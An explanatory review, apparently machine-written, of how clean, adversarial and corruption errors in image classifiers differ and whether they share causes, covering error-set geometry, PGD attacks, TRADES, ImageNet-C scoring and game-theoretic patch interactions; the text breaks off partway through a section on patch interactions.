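# Clean, Adversarial and Corruption Errors in Image Classifiers: How They Differ and Whether They Share Causes

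## The three kinds of error and what one accuracy figure conceals

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "space shuttle". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs. Test accuracy is the share of photographs not used in training for which the network's label matches the one people assigned. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that on ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, the 2012 network AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of test images and the later ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) ranked 326 models on nine qualities, and the top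 model, EVA02-B/14, mislabels about 12%.

These numbers cover only unmodified photographs, but a classifier can also mislabel modified ones. A clean error is a wrong label on an unmodified test image. An adversarial error is a wrong label caused by a small change to the image, computed to fool the classifier. A corruption error is a wrong label on an image degraded by noise, blur, fog or another process that doesn't use the classifier.

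Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example of each kind of error. In the clean error, the classifier labelled an ordinary ImageNet test photograph "elephant" when it showed something else. The corruption and adversarial errors both start from a picture of a panda. When the team added random noise to the picture, the classifier labelled about one noisy copy in a thousand "miniature poodle". When they instead searched for a change that would cause an error, they found a version labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024 from the original. The noisy copies were about 31 away, more than a thousand times as far.

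### The error set

In the computer an image is a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel. The small pictures of CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection common in this research, have 3,072 of them, so each picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, including the great majority that look like nothing at all. Ford and colleagues write E for the error set, the set of all points that the classifier labels wrongly. With it, three accuracy figures take a common form:

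- Clean accuracy is P(x ∉ E), where x is a random unmodified image.
- Corruption robustness is P(x ∉ E), where x is a random corrupted image.
- Adversarial robustness is P(d(x, E) > ε), where x is a random unmodified image, d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make.

All three figures describe the same error set, E. Corruption robustness depends on how much of E lies where corrupted images fall, and adversarial robustness depends on how close E comes to the clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. In principle, E could be so thin that random noise almost never moves an image into it, yet still pass close to every clean image. Real error sets might have that shape, or they might be more like everything on the far side of a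 flat boundary.

### Attacks, budgets and two ways of training

Two common measures of a budget's size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A typical ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The usual way to look for an adversarial error within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). For each colour value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The attacker shifts every value slightly in that direction, moves any value that has left the budget back inside it, and repeats. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) tested their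 networks with 20 steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

PGD can find errors but cannot prove that there are none. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks labelled 56.61% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the 20-step attack, 56.43% under a 1,000-step version, and 81.24% under a different attack, known as C&W. A published adversarial error rate is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, which can be much higher. Zhang and colleagues list five published CIFAR-10 defences that worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker, and better attacks cut their accuracy to between 0% and 15%. Calculating the exact rate is impractical, since Ford and colleagues note that it requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image.

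Two changes to training are common in this field. In adversarial training, the program uses PGD to attack each batch of training images against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their correct labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, this typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Noise augmentation takes far less. Ford and colleagues drew a noise strength at random between zero and a maximum, added Gaussian noise of that strength to the training images, and kept the labels unchanged. The noise does not depend on the network's current weaknesses.

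### ImageNet-C and its file format

The standard test for corruption errors is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were absent from its training.

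ImageNet-C's main score is the mean corruption error. To compute it, one adds up a network's error rates over the five severities of each corruption, divides by AlexNet's total, and averages the resulting percentages over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, while AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A second score, the relative mean corruption error, subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing, so it measures how much corruption raises the error rate. Many newer networks did worse than AlexNet on this second score, which suggests that most of the apparent progress on corrupted images came from lower error on clean ones.

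ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so accuracy on its "Gaussian noise" images reflects two corruptions, noise and then compression. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network, trained with noise augmentation, on the severest Gaussian noise. When they added the noise in memory, without compressing the images afterward, the network labelled 57% of them correctly. On the released JPEG files, it labelled 10% correctly. In one example they give, the network labels a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence after it, though a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

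The file format also changes how much noise augmentation appears to help. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, noise augmentation raised Inception v3's accuracy by 27 points on images corrupted in memory (from 40.3% to 67.5%) but by less than four on the JPEG files (from 36.6% to 40.3%). For the mildest contrast change, noise augmentation lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in memory but raised it by 1.4 on the files. Ford and colleagues found no such problem with CIFAR-10-C, which was released as uncompressed arrays. Two ImageNet-C results are comparable only if both teams used the same version of the images.

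### Where the categories overlap

An unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong already lies in E. Its distance to E is zero, which is within every budget, so it also counts as an adversarial error. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, where they state that a zero perturbation is already adversarial for a misclassified image. The adversarial error rate therefore includes every clean error, and a classifier can improve its adversarial score just by making fewer clean errors.

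Zhang and colleagues separated the two parts. They call the full error rate under attack the robust error. The natural error is the clean error rate. What remains is the boundary error: the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a change within the budget to push them across. The parts add up exactly:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

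The paper proves this for two classes, but the bookkeeping is the same for any number. Applying it to the CIFAR-10 results that Zhang and colleagues report under 20-step PGD gives these splits, in per cent:

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues | 15.1 | 28.3 | 43.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.7 | 40.3 | 53.0 |
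| Penalty for changing output under random noise | 5.4 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Another robust-optimisation method | 72.9 | 3.5 | 76.5 |

The last row shows why boundary error can mislead on its own. That network has by far the smallest boundary error in the table because it classifies few images correctly, which leaves few that an attacker could turn into errors.

The TRADES training loss follows this split, with one term for accuracy on clean images and a second, weighted term that penalises any difference between the network's output on a clean image and its output on the attacked copy. On CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the second term from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Boundary error counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, but the penalty applies to all images.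 On an image the network already misclassifies, the penalty therefore favours the same wrong output under attack. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) lists this mismatch as a fault of TRADES and points to a successor, MART, that handles misclassified images separately.

### A thousand images, counted twice

Every clean error also counts as an adversarial error, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Corruptions such as noise and fog occasionally change a wrong prediction to a correct one, so some clean errors are not corruption errors.

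Take a hypothetical classifier and 1,000 test images. It mislabels 200 of them unmodified, 700 under attack and 350 under some fixed corruption. The 700 must include the original 200, which leaves 500 boundary errors. The 350 could arise in many ways. Suppose that the corruption makes 190 images newly wrong and 40 newly right:

| | Wrong before the change (200) | Right before the change (800) | Total wrong |
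|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong under attack | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Wrong under corruption | 160 | 190 | 350 |

The error rate has gone up by 15 percentage points, or 150 of the 1,000 images, because 190 images are newly wrong and 40 are newly right. A second classifier could show the same rise with 150 images newly wrong and none newly right, and anyone studying why corruption causes errors would then have a different set of images to examine. The relative score for ImageNet-C subtracts the clean error rate, which accounts for the size of the starting error but doesn't separate the newly wrong images from the newly right ones.

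Averaging a model's error rates across the three kinds of error hides which kind it is most prone to. Suppose one model has error rates of 20% on clean images, 70% under attack and 35% under corruption, and another has 20%, 40% and 65%. Both have the same clean accuracy and the same average error rate, about 42%. But the first is better for a camera used in bad weather, and the second is better for a filter that people will try to get around.

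Some real models have the same clean accuracy but opposite robustness profiles. Hesse and colleagues report how much of its clean accuracy each model keeps under attack and under the ImageNet-C corruptions. MobileCLIP-B (LT), trained on images paired with text, and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L both have a clean accuracy of 0.77. MobileCLIP keeps 1% of that under attack and 79% under corruption, while ConvNeXt-L keeps 59% and 66%. The contrast is larger between two models with a clean accuracy of 0.82. A RegNet trained with a 600-epoch recipe keeps 68% under attack and 10% under corruption, while a small SwinV2 keeps 4% and 66%. The models in each pair differ in architecture and training recipe, and those in the first pair also differ in training data, so these comparisons don't show what causes the opposite profiles. The pairs are not anomalies, since the two kinds of robustness have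 almost no rank correlation across all 326 models.

### Whether the true label survives

All of these counts assume that the altered image has the same correct label as the original, as Ford and colleagues state openly. That is seldom in doubt for a change of 8/255, but it may be for severe fog. If the fog hides the panda completely, it is no longer fair to expect the answer "panda", and we learn little about the classifier from a wrong label.

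A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows what can happen when a small change to an input also changes its true label. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, with true labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 100%, because a shift of ε can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, which is lower than the perfect classifier's. Zhang and colleagues use the example to show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but here the trade-off comes from the scoring, which counts the perfect classifier's correct answers as errors when the true label has changed. Muthukumar and colleagues define an adversarial change as one that leaves the true label intact,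 so under their definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial errors.

That definition needs some way of telling when the label survives, and Muthukumar and colleagues propose one. They call a change safe if the true label survives it and unsafe if it does not. Size cannot separate the two. In their example, Gaussian noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation each alter a photograph of a rose hip by the same large ℓ∞ amount, 240/255, and the fruit remains a rose hip. A fourth change of exactly that size turns the picture into one of another class. Their measure, called Projected Displacement, takes direction into account. For an image x and a change δ it is

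PD(x, δ) = the maximum, over unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

An unsafe direction is one along which the true label eventually changes. The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is how far the image could move along u before its true label changes.

Nobody knows the true class boundaries, so the team approximates them. They pick 50 representative training images from every other class, take the direction from x to each, and set g to half the distance. For ImageNet, this gives 49,950 directions per image. A change scores 1 if it moves x halfway to one of those training images, measured along the direction to it, and 2 if it moves x all the way there.

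Muthukumar and colleagues then scored 150 corruptions, 30 styles at five severities, on 5,000 ImageNet images. For comparison, they scored the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes, which are certainly unsafe changes. Most of the corruptions scored well below these. Noise and blur tended to stay under 1 even when strong, but severe weather and digital corruptions scored above it. The team attributes these higher scores to the loss of most of the signal in the image. If so, some of the errors counted at the top severities of ImageNet-C are not meaningful errors. The experiment cannot settle this, because the team assumed from the outset that all 150 corruptions were safe. The high scores may also have a simpler cause. Fog moves every pixel towards pale grey, which brings the image somewhat closer to any pale photograph, whether or not the object is still visible.

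### Three meanings of a shared cause

The claim that clean, adversarial and corruption errors have a common cause has three possible meanings, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim may be that the errors fall on the same images. In the hypothetical thousand, 160 images are wrong both before and after corruption, compared with 70 expected by chance, so clean and corruption errors are related in this sense. Clean and adversarial errors are harder to compare. By definition, every clean error is an adversarial error and none is a boundary error, so neither overlap is informative. A more useful comparison is between the 500 boundary errors and the 190 images that corruption made newly wrong. About 119 images would be in both groups by chance, but the totals allow anything from none to all 190. Finding the actual overlap requires the results for each image. Even a large overlap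 might only mean that some images are hard to classify, because the object is tiny or half hidden, or because the official label is wrong.

The claim may instead be that the errors involve the same features, where a feature is any pattern in the image that changes the classifier's score. Suppose that a network recognises cats mainly by the texture of their fur. Blur removes that texture, and an attacker can overlay a faint trace of another. Both errors then come from the network's reliance on texture, even if they occur on different photographs. Identifying this shared cause takes experiments that alter particular features, or measurements of what the network responds to, because error counts cannot show it.

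The third, practical meaning is that the same intervention removes both kinds of error. This is the easiest to test, since one need only retrain the network and count the errors again, and it matters most to engineers. But it is weaker evidence about mechanism. A larger training set may reduce every kind of error by improving many unrelated things at once. Conversely, two errors may depend on the same texture and still need different remedies, if one training method teaches the network to cope with missing texture and another teaches it to cope with false texture. A fall in both error rates after a change in training is evidence about the features only if somebody has also shown which features the change affected.

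## Geometric arguments linking errors in noise to adversarial errors

Ford and colleagues argue that, near a typical photograph, a real classifier's error set is roughly everything on the far side of a flat boundary, rather than a thin shape that random noise would miss. If so, a classifier that makes even occasional mistakes in random noise must also have adversarial errors close to the photograph. This argument is the strongest case for a common cause of corruption and adversarial errors, and it starts from a classifier simple enough to analyze exactly.

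### The half-space model

A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels according to whether the total passes a threshold. Its decision boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in 3,072. If the classifier labels a clean image x₀ correctly and noise leaves the correct label unchanged, the error set E is a half-space containing everything on the far side of the boundary from x₀.

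Now add Gaussian noise of strength σ, so that every colour value moves by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only one component of this noise matters, the movement straight towards the boundary. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so this component is also a normal random variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The noisy copy is an error when the component exceeds d(x₀, E), the distance from the clean image to the boundary. Let μ be the probability of that, which is the error rate in noise, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Then

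μ = Φ(−d(x₀, E) / σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d(x₀, E) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative for any error rate below one half, so the distance comes out positive.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, which is more than twenty times as far as the nearest error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each colour value by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

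The gap comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the same noise would move a point by only about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions the noise is much longer, but it still moves the image only about 0.1 towards the boundary or away from it. The rest goes in directions that don't affect the label, whereas an attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can move the image entirely in that direction.

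By this formula, cutting the error rate on noisy copies from one in a hundred to one in a million would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48.

### Measurements on neural networks

A neural network's boundary is not flat, but it may be flat enough near a photograph for the formula to hold. To test this, Ford and colleagues measured, for each test image, the noise strength at which 1% of noisy copies are errors and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They used ordinary and noise-augmented networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. At an error rate of 1%, the formula predicts a distance of 2.33σ, so if it holds, a graph of one quantity against the other should be a straight line.

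Most images fell close to the line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both increased noise tolerance and the distance to errors on average, but noise augmentation had the larger effect on tolerance and adversarial training on distance. If the boundary were perfectly flat, the two quantities could only rise in proportion, so adversarial training must also change the boundary's shape.

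PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than the measured ones. The search also stopped at a distance of 1. For an image whose 1% noise level is above about σ = 0.43, the formula predicts that the nearest error is farther away than that, so the experiment could not check the prediction.

The team also drew two-dimensional slices through image space, each passing through a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from PGD. In the two main examples, both errors lie in one connected region whose edge is nearly straight. The paper gives enough detail to compare the prediction with the measurement for three individual errors. The prediction in the middle row comes from applying the formula to the reported error rate.

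| Image and wrong label | Noise strength σ | Predicted distance | Distance found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| Another CIFAR-10 example | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.189 |

All three predictions are within a factor of two. (The paper gives the noise error rate for "frog" as 0.21%, but a predicted distance of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.) The panda also has a much closer error, "indri", at a distance of 0.024. If the indri region were also a half-space, 38% of the noisy pandas would fall in it, but the paper doesn't report any such share. The half-space approximation therefore seems to work for the poodle but not for the indri.

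A second experiment on the image in the middle row gives better evidence that errors in noise have something in common. Ford and colleagues averaged many noisy copies of the image that the model had misclassified. Averaging cancels the random differences between the copies and keeps what they share. The average was still misclassified, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy. The misclassified copies had therefore moved, on the whole, in a common direction that leads out of the correct class.

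In a slice through a clean image and two noise errors, the boundary stays well away from the clean image. The half-space model can explain this, because each noise error lies far from the clean image, mostly in directions parallel to the boundary, and only just past the boundary. A slice through two such errors therefore mostly misses the shortest path from the clean image to the boundary. Another slice is harder to reconcile with a single flat boundary, because the PGD error and the noise error have different wrong labels and so lie in different regions.

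One slice also includes a clean error, the test photograph misclassified as "elephant", along with a heavily altered version of another image that the team had constructed to get the same label. Both lie in one connected region. This is only limited evidence of a shared cause, because the region of all images a network classifies as "elephant" could be connected even if the images in it received that label for quite different reasons.

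### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The half-space formula is exact for linear classifiers and approximate for networks. A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for every classifier. Let E be any set at all, let μ be the share of noisy copies of x₀ that fall in it, and suppose that μ is below one half. Then

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when E is a half-space. The right-hand side is the same as before, but the left-hand side now measures distance from the noisy copies instead of the clean image. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. A half-space keeps its distance better than any other set of the same probability.

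The theorem proves that noisy images have adversarial errors near them, but not that the clean image does. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would then be misclassified, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.17 from the nearest error, as the theorem requires. The clean picture would still be 5.71 from the nearest error. Linking errors in noise to adversarial errors on clean images therefore also requires the measurements showing that real classifiers' boundaries are nearly flat.

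Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the theorem's limit. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. These distances were close to the limit, so the networks are about as robust near noisy images as their error rates in noise allow. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. Large distances require extremely low error rates. Even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, a median distance above 5 requires fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ noisy copies.

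The theorem also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Fog pushes all the pixels towards a similar pale colour, and a loss of contrast pulls them towards the average, so neither affects all directions equally. The error rate in fog so puts no comparable limit on the distance to the nearest error. On benchmarks, training against noise or attacks can raise the error rate in fog and low contrast.

### The MNIST exception

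MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in which most pixels are black or white. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small attacks well but handles noise worse than an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of images correctly, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, it labelled 27.5% correctly, against 81.4% for the ordinary network.

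The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either dark or light. An attacker who may change every pixel only slightly then achieves nothing, because no pixel crosses the threshold. But random noise sometimes changes a pixel by a lot. If the threshold were halfway between black and white, noise at σ = 0.3 would push about one black pixel in twenty across it. Thresholding also makes the network's response far from linear, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

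The MNIST network shows that robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to noise. Certain networks show a link between the two on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a defence suited to one dataset and one measure of perturbation size can break it.

### Theorems that start from clean error

Ford and colleagues start from errors in noise, whereas an earlier group of theorems starts from clean errors. Those theorems are meant to show something stronger, that any classifier with a small clean error rate must have adversarial errors near most ordinary inputs.

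Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The team then ran PGD, returning the point to its own sphere after each step so that its true label stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the original point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

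The theorem bounds the average distance to an error by a quantity proportional to −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where μ is now the clean error rate. The reason is again isoperimetric. Errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap around one pole, but nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface must therefore reach almost to the equator, where most other points are. By the paper's approximation, the best possible average distance in 500 dimensions is about 0.10 at a 1% error rate and about 0.23 at one error in ten million. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the best distance for their error rate. On this task, a network can push adversarial errors much farther away only by making far fewer clean errors.

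*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result from spheres to every distribution with concentration of measure, which means that almost all inputs lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than a distance b from such a set. The theorem states that if a classifier's clean error rate exceeds α(b), an attacker who can move each input by up to b can cause errors on more than half of all inputs.

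To prove this by contradiction, suppose the attacker could reach errors from at most half of the inputs. The other inputs would then make up at least half of the probability, so all but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of them. The errors make up more than α(b), so some errors would lie within b of an input from which the attacker supposedly can't reach any, which is a contradiction.

If photographs were distributed like this, clean errors would make adversarial errors unavoidable, and geometry would be their common cause. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody leave open whether photographs are distributed this way.

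### Whether real images are concentrated

Gilmer and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that the clean error rate alone explains how close adversarial errors are. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical error set, a half-space containing 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. A network with that error rate could therefore be much more robust than this one was.

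Other papers turned this comparison into a general method. They search among sets containing, say, 5% of the images for the one that grows least when every image within the attacker's budget of it is added. The size of the enlarged set is the lowest adversarial error rate found for any classifier with that clean error rate. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched among unions of simple shapes and got 18.1% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among half-spaces and got 6.3%. On artificial Gaussian data, the half-space method returned 84.18%, compared with an exact theoretical answer of 84.13%.

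So a 5% clean error rate guarantees an attacker with the usual budget a gain of only about one percentage point. In the earlier table of CIFAR-10 results, the network trained with TRADES had a boundary error of 28.3% at almost the same budget, so clean errors alone do not force that many adversarial errors on CIFAR-10.

The 6.3% figure is for a hypothetical classifier that labels images correctly outside a chosen half-space and incorrectly inside it. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no training method that can produce such a classifier. The search also doesn't account for which images are hard to tell apart. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that limits on robustness cannot be understood without considering the labels.

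In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher resolution brings real images closer to the theorems' assumptions. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators. They shrank the images in each collection to several sizes, which changes the number of dimensions but not the subject. They then estimated the volume of image space that each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. Theorems that need classes to be spread out over the space therefore give no useful limit. For example, when the team entered their estimates into one of these theorems, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial error was negative.

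The volume estimates are somewhat uncertain because the boxes required about 30,000 images per class and the collections had far fewer. The team added flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies to reach that number, but these may occupy less space than 30,000 separate photographs would.

Attacks nevertheless got easier at higher resolution, by the team's measure, which was the mean squared change per colour value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. For the most robust of 16 networks at each size, this measure fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on the generated pictures between 64 and 400 pixels a side. The larger pictures have 39 times as many colour values, so the measure would fall 39-fold if the straight-line length of an attack stayed the same. It fell by less, so the straight-line distance to an error grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.5, even though the changes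 that caused errors became harder to see. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

None of this undermines the argument from noise, because Gaussian noise around an image is concentrated. The step from clean errors to adversarial errors is weak because it depends on natural images being concentrated, and they may not be.

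### Errors on and off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested that step directly. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface within image space. A printed letter can vary in only a few ways, such as shifting, tilting or stretching, but a picture of it has hundreds of pixels, and most combinations of pixel values don't look like any letter. An attacker can stay on this surface, for example by tilting the letter, or leave it by adding a faint pattern that no real letter would have.

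To know the surface exactly, the team generated their own images by applying random shifts, rotations and other distortions to the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier with ordinary PGD and found that the nearest point on the surface to each adversarial image was almost always the original image, which means the attacks had left the surface at nearly a right angle. Handwritten characters gave the same result, although the team could only approximate their surface from neighbouring images.

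They then made PGD search along the surface by changing a letter's position, slant and size instead of its pixels. This also produced errors, though they were harder to find. Next, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked only test images that each classifier had labelled correctly, so that clean errors could not inflate the attack's success rate. More training data lowered both the clean error rate and the success rate of attacks along the surface. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often regardless of the amount of training data, except against adversarially trained classifiers.

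Adversarial errors on the manifold therefore behave like clean errors that a random test happened to miss, which is almost true by definition, since such images could have appeared in the test set. The finding about ordinary attacks is more informative, because extra data that reduced clean errors should also have reduced ordinary adversarial errors if the same faults caused both. The images were small and simple, and for most of the collections the team had to learn the manifold with a generative model. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the link between clean errors and attacks along the manifold was visibly weaker. But the success rate of ordinary attacks varied just as little with clean error on photographs of faces, and the result was the same when the team measured the size of the change instead.

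This finding is compatible with that of Ford and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict, because random noise also moves images off the manifold. When a letter can be distorted in only six ways but its image has 784 pixels, hardly any of the noise lies along the manifold. Errors in noise and ordinary adversarial errors are then both failures on images unlike any in the training set, whereas clean errors are failures on images like those in it. On this reading, the geometric evidence links noise errors to adversarial errors, but not to most clean errors. The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues fit this reading because their attack stayed on the manifold. Fog is harder to place, since real photographs of foggy scenes exist.

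### The direction of the boundary

A single flat boundary close to a photograph would explain why noise occasionally causes an error and why an attacker can always cause one, but not why the boundary is there.

The two-sphere task is a rare case in which the cause of the errors is visible. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose boundary is a stretched sphere described by 500 coefficients, one per axis. It makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 coefficients were outside that range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. On a random point, the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An attacker breaks this cancellation by moving the point towards the axes where the coefficients are too high. Training on 50 million points brought every coefficient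 into range, and the adversarial errors disappeared. The wrong coefficients caused the errors, but the isoperimetric bound depends only on the overall error rate, so it would be the same for any other set of wrong coefficients with the same rate.

Image classifiers have no such list of coefficients to check, and the half-space formula cannot supply one, because it contains an error rate, a noise strength and a distance, but no direction. Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, so rotating the boundary around the clean image changes none of the three. For example, two classifiers could have equally distant boundaries near a photograph of a cat, but a change in fur texture would move the image across the first boundary, and a change in background colour would move it across the second. Both classifiers would make errors in noise at the same rate, and an attacker would need a change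 of the same length to fool either one.

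## How cooperation between image patches is measured

The half-space formula cannot show which visual patterns lead to an error. One way to look for them is to cover parts of an image, rerun the classifier and see how its score for the true class changes. Parts can work together, so covering them one at a time is not enough. For example, a cat's eye and ear may each be weak evidence for "cat" but strong evidence together. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured this cooperation in attacked images with a tool from game theory. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) later used the tool to compare clean, adversarial and corruption errors.

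### Patches as players

The measure comes from the study of how a team should divide a reward its members earned together. Here the players are patches of the image, and the reward is the classifier's score for the true class. Ren and colleagues cut each image into a 16-by-16 grid of n = 256 patches. Let N be the set of all patches, and let v(S) be the score when only the patches in S are visible. They mask each remaining patch by filling it with an average taken over many images. v(N) is then the score for the whole image, and v(∅) is the score when every patch is masked.

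The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each player a share of the reward. Imagine uncovering the patches one at a time in a random sequence and noting how much the score changes when patch i appears. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of that change over all possible sequences:

φ(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of sequences in which exactly the patches in S appear before i. The changes in every sequence add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too.

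Take a picture with only three patches and these scores, on an arbitrary scale:

| Visible patches | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score v | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

There are six possible sequences. Patch 1 comes first in two of them and adds 0.2, and it comes last in two and adds 0.4. In the remaining two it comes second, adding 0.8 if patch 2 came first and 0.2 if patch 3 did. Patch 1's average contribution is about 0.37. Patch 2 has the same value, and patch 3 has about −0.03, because it lowers the score when it joins the other two. Before rounding, the three values add up to 0.7.

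### Interactions and their order

A Shapley value is one number per patch, so it doesn't show whether patches 1 and 2 earn their shares separately or together. For that, one compares the effect of showing both patches with the sum of their separate effects, while some set S of other patches stays visible:

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

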